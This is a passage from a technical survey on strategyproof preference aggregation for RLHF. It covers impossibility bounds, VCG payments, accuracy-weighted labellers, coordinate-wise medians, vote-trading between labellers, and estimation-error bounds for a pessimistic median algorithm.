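For example, suppose a learner picks either answer *b* for certain or a coin toss between *a* and *c*, whichever labeller 1's reported parameter favours. She has no reason to lie. In the election built from this learner, a voter who ranks the candidates *a*, *b*, *c* gets *b*, because the construction assumes that *b* is worth 0.99 to her and the coin toss only 0.5. But if *b* is really worth 0.1 to her, she would prefer the coin toss, and she can get it by falsely ranking *b* last. The election can therefore be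 manipulated even though the learner cannot, so Gibbard's 1977 theorem does not apply to the election.

This is not a counterexample to Theorem 3.5, because a learner that follows only one person's preferences still serves the others badly. But the proof establishes the bound for learners that have the exact value of every parameter and don't randomise, not for all randomising learners that respond to the strength of preferences. Gibbard's 1978 extension might help, but the proof would have to apply it directly to the learner.

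Randomising also helps when there are few answers. A system that ignores the labels and picks one of *m* answers uniformly at random is strategyproof, and if no reward is negative, it achieves at least 1/*m* of the best welfare. With four answers and 100 labellers, that is at least 25%, far above 1/*k* = 1%. *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (2019) presents a truthful scheme that guarantees a share of order $m^{-2/3}$, regardless of the number of voters. This share shrinks more slowly than 1/*m* as answers are added. These guarantees are consistent with the argument for lotteries, which uses *k* + *K* answers. A ceiling of 1/*k* on randomising systems is possible only when there are at least as many answers as labellers.

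### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 3.5 relies on labellers being able to rank the answers in any order. Giving each answer its own feature ensures this, but answers that share features may not allow it. If the only feature is length, for instance, and the answers have 100, 200 and 300 words, a linear reward always ranks either the shortest or the longest first, so a majority vote between those two is strategyproof. In general, linear rewards over *d* features can produce every ranking of at most *d* + 1 answers. Since language models often have thousands of features, this limit alone offers little protection.

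The election in the proof also doesn't depend on how strongly people feel. For a learner that doesn't randomise, this follows from strategyproofness. Suppose two reward parameters rank the answers identically, but the learner gives different answers for them. Labellers with either parameter prefer the same one of those two answers, so those who get the worse one would gain by reporting the other parameter. If the learner can randomise, strength of preference can matter, as the coin-toss example showed. *Truthful approximations to range voting* (2013) therefore states Gibbard's characterisation only for rules that use rankings alone.

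Finally, honesty must be a labeller's best choice whatever the other labellers do. The weaker standard requires honesty to be best only when the others are honest too. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan include a version of this weaker standard among their goals. Their annotators choose how much effort to make as well as whether to be truthful, and the proposed mechanism relies on agreement between peers. In the abstract, they describe the mechanism's guarantees as results they hope to prove.

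Collecting more comparisons does not help. The bound does not depend on their number, *n*, and the four-labeller calculation already assumed that the system had the exact value of every parameter. Adding labellers makes the worst case worse, because a dictator represents a smaller share of a larger group. The bound is 1/2 for two labellers, 3/4 for four and 99/100 for a hundred.

A designer can avoid the theorem by restricting the problem, accepting a small gain, or using payments. One restriction is to assume that the policy can adjust each feature independently, so the achievable average features form a box. A rule based on medians is then strategyproof if the system knows the reported parameters. Lederer instead restricts preferences, requiring honesty to be best only for voters whose utility functions belong to a chosen set. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume a box and also accept a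 small gain, because their system must estimate the parameters from noisy labels.

The table shows why one might accept a small gain from lying. Labeller 1 already gets 0.99 from the answer that is best for the group, so lying could gain her at most 0.01. Making her a dictator removes her incentive to lie but lowers average welfare by almost 0.75. However, an $\varepsilon$-strategyproof rule has to keep the gain small in every case, so this example doesn't prove that tolerating a gain of 0.01 would always recover the lost welfare.

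### Charging labellers for their influence

With money, a designer can maximise welfare and still make honesty the best policy. The standard method is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each person for the loss that her report causes to everyone else. If the system picks answer $x^*$, labeller *i* pays

$$\text{charge}_i = \max_x \sum_{j\neq i} r_j(x) - \sum_{j\neq i} r_j(x^*),$$

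where $r_j$ is labeller *j*'s reported reward. After the charge, labeller *i* is left with her own true reward plus the others' reported rewards for $x^*$, minus an amount she cannot affect. An honest report makes the system maximise exactly that sum.

In the first example of the last section, labeller 1 gained 1/4 by pretending to dislike caution, which reduced labeller 2's reward by 1/2. Under VCG, labeller 1 would have to pay that 1/2, leaving her with 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. If she were honest, she would pay nothing and get 1/2. But VCG charges labellers for their influence on the outcome, whether or not they lie. Labeller 2 would owe 1/4 even if both were honest, because without her the system would have chosen the answer that labeller 1 prefers.

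Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, apply this idea to labellers who report probabilities, for example 60% for one answer and 40% for another. They assume that each labeller weighs how close the combined opinion is to her own against any charge she pays. In their example, everyone else reports (0.2, 0.8), and the rule takes the lowest probability reported for each answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A labeller who honestly reports (0.6, 0.4) gets a combined opinion of (1/3, 2/3), but if she reports (13/15, 2/15), she gets exactly (0.6, 0.4). She would not exaggerate further, because she wants the model to reflect her uncertainty, whereas a labeller of the kind Kleine Buening and colleagues describe would, because she wants her preferred answer every time. Park and colleagues choose the combined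 opinion that minimises the total distance from all the reports, charge each labeller for how much her report increases that distance for the others, and prove that honesty is then a dominant strategy.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* assumes that each group maximises its members' total reward from the trained model minus the group's payment. The payment rule adapts VCG to a training objective that also penalises moving too far from the initial model. For common versions of that penalty, any other payment rule that keeps groups honest can differ from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. The method requires the objective to be a sum over groups, so it doesn't cover Nash welfare or MaxMin-RLHF.

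Payments don't remove the effect of estimation error. If the system's reward model differs from the reported one by at most $\varepsilon$ for every answer, a group of *w* members can still gain up to $2w\varepsilon$ by misreporting. For a group of five and an error of 0.02, the limit is 0.2. Computing the charges exactly takes one extra training run per group, to find out what the other groups would have got without it. Reusing checkpoints from the main run avoids these runs but weakens the guarantee of honesty. Stopping the extra runs early preserves the guarantee, but the provider may owe a group money.

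Kleine Buening and colleagues object that payments are often impractical, and Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, point to complicated billing. Park and colleagues, whose paper both groups cite, had already argued that charging labellers is feasible, especially where everyone must share one model. They suggested that a government agency could use taxes and a company could adjust what it pays each labeller. Since many labellers already earn wages, a company could deduct the charge from a fixed fee without changing the incentives.

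A harder problem is deciding how much money a unit of reward is worth. VCG assumes that rewards and charges are in the same unit, but under Bradley-Terry the scale of a labeller's rewards comes from how consistently she chooses, which doesn't measure their value in money. Suppose one unit of reward is worth $10 to labeller 1, but the system charges $1 per unit. Honesty is worth $5 to her, and the lie is worth $7.50 minus a $0.50 charge, or $7, so she lies. A labeller with strong political convictions or a wealthy sponsor could be in this position.

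### Weighting labellers by accuracy

Hao and Duan avoid payments by making influence itself the reward. Labelling takes place over *T* rounds. In each round, labellers report the probability that one answer is better than another, and the system combines the reports in a weighted average. It later learns which answer customers actually preferred, and multiplies each labeller's weight by

$$1 - \alpha \times (\text{her average squared error}),$$

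where $\alpha$ is a small step size. They assume that a labeller wants the largest possible total weight over all the rounds.

A labeller minimises her expected squared error by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the first answer has a 60% chance of being preferred and reports 0.6, her expected error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If she reports 1 instead, it is 0.4 × 1² = 0.4, so she expects to lose more weight.

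Over time the system comes to rely on the most accurate labellers. Its performance is measured by regret, which is its total squared error minus that of the labeller who turns out to have been best. The proof in the 2026 successor, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, bounds regret over $T$ rounds by $3\sqrt{T\ln k/2}$, where $k$ is the number of labellers (*N* in that paper). With five labellers, the bound averages about 0.27 per round over 100 rounds and 0.027 over 10,000.

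The method needs an outcome to check the reports against. The successor concentrates on questions with verifiable answers, such as whether a road was congested, which road sensors can settle afterwards. It notes that generic crowdsourcing tasks lack such a check. When labellers disagree because their tastes differ, no later measurement can show whose preference was correct. Using customers' choices as the standard turns labelling into a prediction task, and the method then reduces the weight of a labeller with unusual but sincere tastes unless she reports what customers will prefer rather than her own preference.

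The guarantee also depends on labellers caring about their weight. A labeller who cares instead about the trained model could report honestly for many rounds to build up weight, then lie in the last round, when she has no future weight to lose. A rule that works for labellers who care about results can also fail for those who want influence. If the system adopts the median report each time, a labeller who wants the adopted number to be close to her own opinion has no reason to lie. But Hao and Duan find that labellers who want their own report to be adopted all converge on a common number, which need not match anyone's opinion.

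## Coordinate-wise medians when preferences are known exactly

The impossibility argument applies when labellers can rank the answers in any order. If preferences have more structure, some rules are strategyproof without payments or a dictator. The simplest case is a choice along a line.

### The median on a line

Suppose three labellers are choosing a typical length for a chatbot's answers. Their ideal lengths are 100, 200 and 600 words, and each likes a length less the further it is from her ideal. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If the system averages the lengths they report, honest reports give 300 words, but the third labeller can get her ideal of 600 by reporting 1,500, because (100 + 200 + 1,500)/3 = 600.

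If the system adopts the median, 200 words, exaggerating doesn't help her, because a median depends on how many labellers are on each side of it and not on how far away they are. Her ideal is already above the median, so asking for 1,500 or 15,000 words leaves the median at 200. She can move it only by asking for fewer than 200 words, which makes the answers even shorter. Similarly, the labeller who wants 100 words can only raise the median, and the one who wants 200 already has her ideal.

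Moulin (1980) showed in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* that medians are essentially the only strategyproof rules when people report just their ideal points. As Barberà states the result in *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives*, a rule that treats *k* people alike is strategyproof exactly when it takes the median of their reports and *k* + 1 fixed numbers, called phantom voters. With three people, putting two phantoms at each end of the line gives the ordinary median, and putting three at the bottom and one at the top gives the smallest report.

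### One median for each feature

In reward learning, a labeller reports *d* weights instead of one ideal point. Kleine Buening and colleagues take the median of the labellers' weights separately for each feature. They then choose the best policy for the resulting weights, called the coordinate-wise median. Their full algorithm also allows for estimation error, but in this section the reported weights are known exactly.

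The rule is strategyproof only under an assumption about what the system can achieve. A policy $\pi$ affects a labeller only through its average features $z_\pi$, and Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the achievable averages fill a hyperrectangle (a box). Each feature's average can then take any value between its lowest and highest limits, whatever the averages of the other features. If all the limits are −1 and 1, the achievable set is $[-1,1]^d$.

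In a box, the best policy for a median vector $\mu$ is easy to find. The system maximises

$$\langle \mu, z\rangle = \mu_1 z_1 + \dots + \mu_d z_d,$$

and since it can set each $z_j$ without affecting the others, it maximises each term separately. It sets $z_j = 1$ if $\mu_j$ is positive and $z_j = -1$ if $\mu_j$ is negative. The size of $\mu_j$ makes no difference.

For example, take three labellers whose weights on directness and caution are (2, −1), (−1, 3) and (0.5, 1). The medians are 0.5 and 1, so the system makes its answers as direct and as cautious as it can. The first labeller would prefer less caution, but reporting (2, −100) doesn't help her, because the median of −100, 3 and 1 is still 1.

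With an odd number of labellers, the median weight is positive exactly when most of the weights are positive. The rule therefore amounts to a majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature. This ignores how much each labeller cares, which can reduce welfare.

Adding phantom voters would make the outcome vary with the size of the majority while keeping the rule strategyproof. In a box, a labeller's ideal level for any feature she cares about is either 1 or −1. With three labellers and phantoms at −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, the median of ideals and phantoms is −1 if nobody wants more of the feature, −1/3 if one labeller does, 1/3 if two do and 1 if all three do.

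### Why no labeller can gain alone

The proof follows Kleine Buening and colleagues. Fix what everyone except labeller *i* reports, honest or not. Her true utility is a sum with one term, $\theta^*_{i,j} z_j$, for each feature, and her reported weight on a feature affects only that feature's median. It is therefore enough to show that she cannot increase any single term. Take a feature to which she gives a positive weight. (For a negative weight, reverse all the signs.)

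If she reports honestly and the median is positive, the system sets $z_j = 1$, the highest achievable level, so no other report can improve on it.

If she reports honestly and the median is negative, the system sets $z_j = -1$, and she would like to raise $z_j$. Her own weight is positive, so the negative median must be another labeller's entry, and her report is already above it. Any other positive report leaves the median unchanged, and a negative report either leaves it unchanged or lowers it, so the median stays negative whatever she reports.

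A feature with zero weight adds nothing to her utility. No term can increase, so her gain is never positive and the rule is exactly strategyproof.

This also deals with the invented preferences that worked well against the averaging rule. A labeller who is indifferent to caution can pretend to dislike it and may change how cautious the system is, but in a box this doesn't affect how direct it is. The proof covers every vector she might report, so she cannot gain by editing individual labels either, as long as her honest labels would have revealed her parameter exactly. A labeller who always marks the answer she prefers, which the formal definition treats as exaggeration, affects the outcome no more than an honest labeller with the same tastes.

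When the number of labellers is even, the proof depends on how the median is defined. The usual convention is to average the two middle values, which can reward misreporting. With one feature and two labellers whose weights are 1 and −2, the average is −0.5, so the system sets the feature to −1. If the first labeller reports 3 instead, the average becomes 0.5 and the feature moves to 1, a gain of 2 for her. Always using the lower of the two middle values, or always the upper, prevents this.

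A median of exactly zero gives the system no basis for choosing a level of that feature, so it needs a fixed rule for each feature, such as always choosing −1. If the rule for one feature depended on the level chosen for another, a labeller could misreport on a feature she barely cares about, accepting a worse level there, to get the level she prefers on a tied feature that matters to her.

None of this contradicts the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, because labellers cannot have every possible ranking when the options form a box. The four corners of a square can be ranked in 24 ways, but linear rewards produce only eight strict rankings, since a labeller's least favourite corner is always opposite her favourite. The answers used to prove the 1/*k* limit on strategyproof learners do not form a box, because their mixtures have non-negative features that add up to 1.

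Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti (1993), in *Generalized median voter schemes and committees*, extended Moulin's theorem to several dimensions. They proved that if preferences are single-peaked in a multidimensional sense and every outcome is possible, a strategyproof rule must be a generalised median voter scheme. Such a scheme applies a variant of the median to each dimension separately, and the variant may differ between dimensions. The theorem assumes that ideal points can lie anywhere in the box. Labellers with linear rewards and no zero weights have their ideal points at the corners, so other rules may also be strategyproof for them.

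### When the features do not fill a box

Without the box, a single labeller can gain by exaggerating. In an example not from the paper, the system can give two answers, *a* with features (1, 0) and *b* with features (0, 1). Two labellers report (0, 1) and (2, 1), and the third labeller's true parameter is (0.9, 0.5).

| Third labeller's report | Coordinate-wise median | System's answer | Her true utility |
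|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5), honest | (0.9, 1) | *b* | 0.5 |
| (2, 0.5) | (2, 1) | *a* | 0.9 |

She gains 0.4 without reversing a preference. Randomising between the two answers does not prevent this, because every mixture lies on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), where more of one feature means less of the other. The system therefore has to compare the sizes of the two median weights. If it could reach every point of the square $[0,1]^2$, it would choose (1, 1) whether or not she exaggerated.

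A better choice of coordinates fixes this example. On the line between the two answers, only the frequency with which the system gives *a* can vary. A labeller's preference along that line depends on her first weight minus her second, which is −1, 1 and 0.4 for the three labellers. The median is 0.4, so the system answers *a*, and the third labeller gets her 0.9 by telling the truth. The same approach works whenever the achievable set is a slanted box, provided the medians use the new features, because a linear change of features can straighten the box while keeping rewards linear.

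When the feasible set is not a box, choosing each coordinate separately can give a point outside it. *Strategy-Proof Voting on Compact Ranges* (Barberà, Massó and Serizawa, 1998) studies people who report ideal points, and its first example is a triangle, the set of non-negative pairs that add up to at most 1. Three people have ideal points at (5/8, 2/8), (4/8, 2/8) and (2/8, 5/8). Taking the median report in the first dimension and the largest in the second would be strategyproof in a box, but here it gives (4/8, 5/8), which is outside the triangle because it adds up to 9/8.

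For triangles and their higher-dimensional versions, they work out when a quota rule avoids this problem. Such a rule raises each feature to the highest level that at least *Q* people support. With *d* features and *k* people (their *m* and *n*), the result is always achievable only if

$$Q > \frac{d-1}{d}\,k.$$

When *k* is odd, the ordinary median has *Q* = (*k* + 1)/2, which is enough for two features but not for three or more features with at least three people. For example, the median of the ideals (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½) is (½, ½, ½), which adds up to 1.5. If there are at least as many features as people, *Q* must equal *k*, so any one person can hold every feature at zero. Barberà and colleagues construct non-dictatorial strategyproof rules for much more irregular shapes, but they assume that each person's ideal among all conceivable outcomes is achievable. These rules do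 not apply to a labeller with linear rewards who likes both features, because she would always want more of each than the triangle allows.

Whether a language model's features could fill a box depends partly on the prompts. The assumption concerns averages, so a single prompt need not offer every combination. Suppose half the prompts are factual questions whose answers differ only in directness, with features (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The other half are requests for advice whose answers differ only in caution, with features (0, 1) or (0, −1). A system that can randomise its answers separately for each kind of prompt can reach every pair of averages between −½ and ½. A designer might come close to satisfying the assumption by picking a few features that vary independently and checking which averages the system can achieve.

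Features taken from inside a pre-trained network are less promising because ordinary training does not make it possible to adjust one while holding the others fixed. Even features with plain meanings can conflict. For example, an answer cannot be both very short and very detailed. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume the box instead of deriving it from any property of language models, and leave restricted classes of policies to future work.

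The common penalty for moving too far from the initial model can let a labeller gain by misreporting even when there is only one feature. Suppose training maximises $\mu z - z^2/2$ over levels *z* between −1 and 1, where $\mu$ is the median reported weight and the second term is the penalty. Training then sets *z* to the median, or to the nearest limit if the median is outside that range. If the true weights are −1, 0.2 and 3, truthful reports give *z* = 0.2. The middle labeller can report 1 instead, which moves *z* to 1 and raises her reward from 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to 0.2. Without the penalty, truthful reports would already give *z* = 1, so she would gain nothing by misreporting.

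### How two labellers can gain together

Strategyproofness holds the other labellers' reports fixed, so it does not rule out gains from agreements between labellers. In another invented example, the achievable set is the square $[-1,1]^2$, and three labellers have parameters (3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−1, −1). The median is (−1, −1) if all three are honest. Labellers 1 and 2 can both do better by agreeing to report (3, 3).

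| Reports of labellers 1 and 2 | Average features | Labeller 1's utility | Labeller 2's utility | Labeller 3's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | (−1, −1) | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Both report (3, 3) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 1 honest, 2 reports (3, 3) | (1, −1) | 4 | −4 | 0 |

Labellers 1 and 2 each gain 4 by trading votes, as legislators do when they support each other's bills. Labeller 1 cares most about the first feature but is outvoted on it two to one, and labeller 2 is in the same position on the second. By supporting each other, they win both votes. Labeller 1 gains 6 on the first feature and loses 2 on the second.

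No amount of data removes this gain, because the example already assumes that the system knows every reported parameter exactly. A cap on the length of the parameters doesn't prevent it either, because reports of (3, 1) and (1, 3) would have the same effect and are the same length as the honest ones.

With only one feature, labellers cannot accept a loss on one feature in return for a gain on another. To turn a majority against the feature into a majority for it, someone who wants less of it has to report that she wants more. Any group that changes the outcome therefore includes someone who would have been better off refusing. *Individual versus group strategy-proofness* gives conditions on preferences under which every rule that stops individuals from gaining by misreporting also stops groups from doing so. Preferences over several separate features do not always meet these conditions.

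Barberà's slides give a small example of such preferences, in which two voters consider two candidates for a club and one vote is enough to admit a candidate. Each voter wants a different candidate, but would rather admit nobody than both. If they vote honestly, both candidates get in. If they agree not to vote for anyone, neither gets in, and both voters are better off. Changing how many votes a feature needs therefore does not reliably prevent trades. Letting a different labeller decide each feature does not prevent them either, since two labellers could each use their own feature to please the other. A single dictator over all the features would have nobody to trade with, but this would bring the loss of welfare that the impossibility theorem describes.

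A trade can raise or lower the group's average welfare. In the example, it raises average welfare from −2/3 to 2/3, the highest achievable, because it lets labellers 1 and 2 act on strong preferences that a majority vote does not reflect. But if labeller 3's parameter were (−5, −5), the same trade would still benefit the other two while lowering average welfare from 2 to −2.

The last row of the table shows why such an agreement may not hold. Labeller 1 does better by reporting honestly whether labeller 2 keeps her promise (4 instead of 2) or breaks it (−2 instead of −4), as strategyproofness guarantees. The agreement is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both labellers do better if both keep their word but each does better by breaking it. Two strangers who never see each other's labels would struggle to keep such an agreement, but an employer who can inspect both sets of labels could enforce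 it.

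## Bounding the gain when rewards are estimated from comparisons

If the achievable features form a box and the system knows every reported weight exactly, taking the median weight for each feature is strategyproof. With only *n* comparisons per labeller, the system can only estimate the weights, and a small error can flip the sign of a median that is close to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), therefore combines the median with margins of error. They argue that a labeller can gain only a little by misreporting under this algorithm. Their proof has a gap, and closing it requires a change to the algorithm.

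### From labels to a policy

The algorithm fits a separate estimate $\hat\theta_i$ to each labeller's marks. How far that estimate could be from the truth depends on the pairs she judged. Let $x_{i,j}$ be the features of the first answer in her *j*-th pair minus those of the second, and define

$$\Sigma_i = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n x_{i,j}x_{i,j}^\top, \qquad \|v\|_{\Sigma_i}^2 = v^\top\Sigma_i v = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \langle v, x_{i,j}\rangle^2.$$

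If *v* is the difference between two reward parameters, $\|v\|_{\Sigma_i}$ is the typical amount by which they differ on the reward gap within one of her pairs. Two parameters that differ only in the weight they give to caution are close by this measure if the options in each of her pairs were about equally cautious, because we could not tell the parameters apart from her marks.

Around each estimate the algorithm draws a confidence set,

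$$C_i = \{\theta : \|\hat\theta_i-\theta\|_{\Sigma_i} \le f\}, \qquad f \approx \sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the acceptable probability that at least one of the *k* sets misses the parameter behind its labeller's marks. The set is an ellipsoid, longest in the directions about which her pairs say least.

The algorithm then considers every way of picking one parameter from each ellipsoid and taking the coordinate-wise median. These possible medians form a set $\mathcal C$. It scores each policy by its worst result over that set and returns the policy with the best score:

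$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\theta\in\mathcal C}\langle\theta,z_\pi\rangle.$$

This use of the worst case is the pessimism in the algorithm's name. Zhu and colleagues show that it can help even with one honest labeller, using a problem with four answers. In that problem, a policy chosen using only the maximum likelihood estimate has an expected suboptimality of at least 0.1, however large *n* is. The pessimistic policy's suboptimality shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, with high probability, because pessimism lowers the estimated value of answers that rarely appear in the comparisons.

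Pessimism also leaves labellers a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the system can set a single feature anywhere from −1 to 1, and three labellers have weights of 1, −1 and 0.1. Each estimate is exactly right, with a margin of 0.15. The median weight is the third labeller's, and its interval runs from −0.05 to 0.25. Because the median could have either sign, the policy with the best worst case sets the feature to 0. If the third labeller instead marks comparisons as if her weight were 1, her interval becomes 0.85 to 1.15, the median is certainly positive, and the system sets the feature to 1, which gains her 0.1.

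She gained because her honest marks were too weak to count as a vote. A labeller with a weight of 2 would have gained nothing by misreporting, since her honest interval would already have been positive. The labellers who can gain this way care little about the feature, so their gain is limited.

### Theorem 4.1 and the coverage coefficient

Theorem 4.1 states that, for every labeller *i*, every misreport and any data from the others, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

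$$\text{gain}_i \le c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \kappa_i = \max_\pi \|z_\pi\|_{\Sigma_i^{-1}} = \max_\pi\sqrt{z_\pi^\top\Sigma_i^{-1}z_\pi}.$$

Here *c* is a constant and $\kappa_i$ is the coverage coefficient, which is large when some policy's average features point in a direction that labeller *i*'s pairs barely cover.

For example, suppose the two features are directness and caution, and every combination of values between −1 and 1 is achievable. If half of a labeller's pairs differ by one unit of directness and the other half by one unit of caution, $\Sigma_i$ has 1/2 in each diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere. Its inverse has diagonal entries of 2, so $\kappa_i = \sqrt{2+2} = 2$. If only 2% of her pairs differ in caution and the rest differ in directness, the inverse has diagonal entries of about 1.02 and 50, and $\kappa_i$ rises to about 7.1. The labeller cannot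 change $\kappa_i$ by lying, because it depends on the pairs she receives and not on her marks.

The coverage coefficient also depends on where each feature's zero lies, which has nothing to do with anyone's preferences. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two answers whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Because both answers have the same first feature, comparing them gives no information about the first weight. The coefficient therefore grows without limit as the small correction that makes $\Sigma_i$ invertible shrinks to zero, even though the first weight doesn't affect which answer is better. Zhu and colleagues solve this by subtracting a reference vector from every feature vector. With (1, 0) as the reference, the coefficient is at most 1.

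Kleine Buening and colleagues use no reference vector, so their bound can be very large even when the missing information does not matter. The zero point also affects what the system does. A pessimistic rule sets a feature to zero when the median's sign is uncertain. Zero is a compromise for a feature that runs from −1 to 1, but the lowest level for one that runs from 0 to 1.

### Why the estimates concentrate

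The bound on the gain rests on a bound on the estimation error, which Kleine Buening and colleagues take from Zhu and colleagues. It says that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma \le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}},$$

where *C* is a constant and $\gamma$ measures the curvature of the logistic loss. (The labeller's index *i* is dropped here.) The derivation compares the slope of the loss at the true parameter with its curvature.

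Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the average of $-\log P_\theta$ over the *n* marks, so that the estimate $\hat\theta$ minimises $\ell$. Let $y_j$ be 1 if the labeller marks the first answer in pair *j* and 0 otherwise. Differentiating the loss at the true parameter gives

$$\nabla\ell(\theta^*) = -\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \xi_jx_j, \qquad \xi_j = y_j-\sigma(\langle\theta^*,x_j\rangle).$$

Each $\xi_j$ is the surprise in one mark. If the labeller marks the first answer 73% of the time, the surprise is 0.27 when she does and −0.73 when she doesn't. The surprises are independent and have mean zero, and each has a variance of at most 1/4. With unlimited data they would cancel out, so the gradient of the loss would be zero at the true parameter.

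To see how well they cancel with *n* marks, stack the vectors $x_j$ as the rows of a matrix *X*. Then

$$\|\nabla\ell(\theta^*)\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \frac1n\,\xi^\top P\,\xi, \qquad P = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top.$$

The matrix *P* projects the list of *n* surprises onto the *d*-dimensional space of patterns that the features could explain. Only this part of the noise can cause error in the estimate. The diagonal entries of *P* add up to *d*, so the average of $\xi^\top P\xi$ is at most *d*/4, which is why the bound depends on the dimension.

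The length $\|P\xi\|$ is a convex function of the surprises, and it never changes by more than the distance the surprises move. A standard inequality for such functions of bounded independent variables shows that it rarely exceeds its average by much. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\nabla\ell(\theta^*)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{2}+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\right).$$

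A small slope at the true parameter means that the minimum is nearby only if the loss curves upwards fast enough. The curvature contributed by a pair with reward difference *u* is proportional to

$$\sigma'(u) = \frac{1}{2+e^u+e^{-u}},$$

which is 1/4 at *u* = 0 and falls towards zero as the difference grows. Let $\gamma$ be its smallest value over the reward differences that the caps allow. Writing $\Delta = \hat\theta-\theta^*$, and using the fact that $\hat\theta$ has the lowest loss,

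$$0 \ge \ell(\hat\theta)-\ell(\theta^*) \ge \langle\nabla\ell(\theta^*),\Delta\rangle+\frac\gamma2\|\Delta\|^2_\Sigma.$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which limits an inner product by the product of two lengths, says that $-\langle\nabla\ell(\theta^*),\Delta\rangle$ is at most $\|\nabla\ell(\theta^*)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$. Rearranging gives

$$\|\Delta\|_\Sigma \le \frac2\gamma\|\nabla\ell(\theta^*)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} \le \frac{\sqrt d+2\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}}{\gamma\sqrt n},$$

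which is the bound above with its constant written out.

Strong preferences are hard to measure, and $\gamma$ accounts for this. If a labeller marks one answer as better than another 99.9% of the time, the difference in reward between them could be 7 or 8, and it takes many comparisons to tell which. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave $\gamma$ out of the formula for *f* and absorb it into the constant in Theorem 4.1, but a designer who runs the algorithm has to include it, or the ellipsoids will be too small.

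The value published by Zhu and colleagues, $\gamma = 1/(2+e^{-LB}+e^{LB})$, appears to be too large. If feature vectors have length up to *L*, their differences can have length up to 2*L*, so reward differences can reach 2*BL*. The exponents should then be ±2*LB*, as in a later theorem in the same paper. With *BL* = 1, this correction lowers $\gamma$ from 0.197 to 0.105 and nearly doubles the error bound.

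The derivation also requires the estimate to respect the cap *B*, because otherwise the curvature between the estimate and the truth has no positive lower bound. Zhu and colleagues impose the cap when they compute the estimate. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave it out of the maximisation, so a labeller whose marks are perfectly consistent might have no finite estimate. If her pairs leave some direction unexplored, $\Sigma$ has no inverse. In that case, Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix to $\Sigma$, which adds $\lambda B^2$ under the square root in the error bound.

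### From estimation error to the gain

Kleine Buening and colleagues first assume that the system has labeller *i*'s exact weights and estimates everyone else's. For any fixed values of the others' parameters, the median argument applies, so she cannot gain by reversing the sign of a weight. They conclude that honesty remains her best choice when the algorithm takes the worst case over all such values.

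They then allow for uncertainty about her own weights. Hold the others' data fixed. Let $\pi^\circ$ be the policy the algorithm would return if it knew her true parameter $\theta_i^*$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy it returns when it has only the ellipsoid $C_i$ from her honest marks. If no misreport can give her more than $\pi^\circ$ does, then her gain from misreporting is at most $J_i(\pi^\circ)-J_i(\hat\pi)$. Define her own worst case as $m(\pi)=\min_{\theta\in C_i}\langle\theta,z_\pi\rangle$. Then

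$$J_i(\pi^\circ)-J_i(\hat\pi) = \big[J_i(\pi^\circ)-m(\pi^\circ)\big]+\big[m(\pi^\circ)-m(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[m(\hat\pi)-J_i(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The last bracket is at most zero whenever the ellipsoid contains her true parameter, because the worst case over a set cannot exceed the value at a point in it. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that the middle bracket is also at most zero, because the algorithm chose $\hat\pi$ for its worst case. The first bracket is the largest value of $\langle\theta_i^*-\theta,z_{\pi^\circ}\rangle$ over the ellipsoid, and Cauchy-Schwarz gives

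$$\langle\theta_i^*-\theta,z_{\pi^\circ}\rangle \le \|\theta_i^*-\theta\|_{\Sigma_i}\|z_{\pi^\circ}\|_{\Sigma_i^{-1}} \le 2f\,\|z_{\pi^\circ}\|_{\Sigma_i^{-1}},$$

since two points in the ellipsoid are at most 2*f* apart.

The last factor measures how well her pairs cover the policy $\pi^\circ$, which depends on the other labellers' data. A dominant strategy has to work for all data they might submit, so Kleine Buening and colleagues replace the factor with its largest value over all policies, $\kappa_i$. By contrast, the suboptimality bound of Zhu and colleagues needs good coverage only of the best policy.

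A designer who accepts a weaker guarantee needs less coverage. Kleine Buening and colleagues remark, without writing out a proof, that if honesty only has to be a labeller's best reply to honest labellers, her data need to cover only the policy that the algorithm returns when everyone is honest. The difference could be large. In the example where 2% of pairs vary in caution, the factor for covering a policy with features (1, 0) is about 1.01 instead of 7.1.

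### Decisions with several steps

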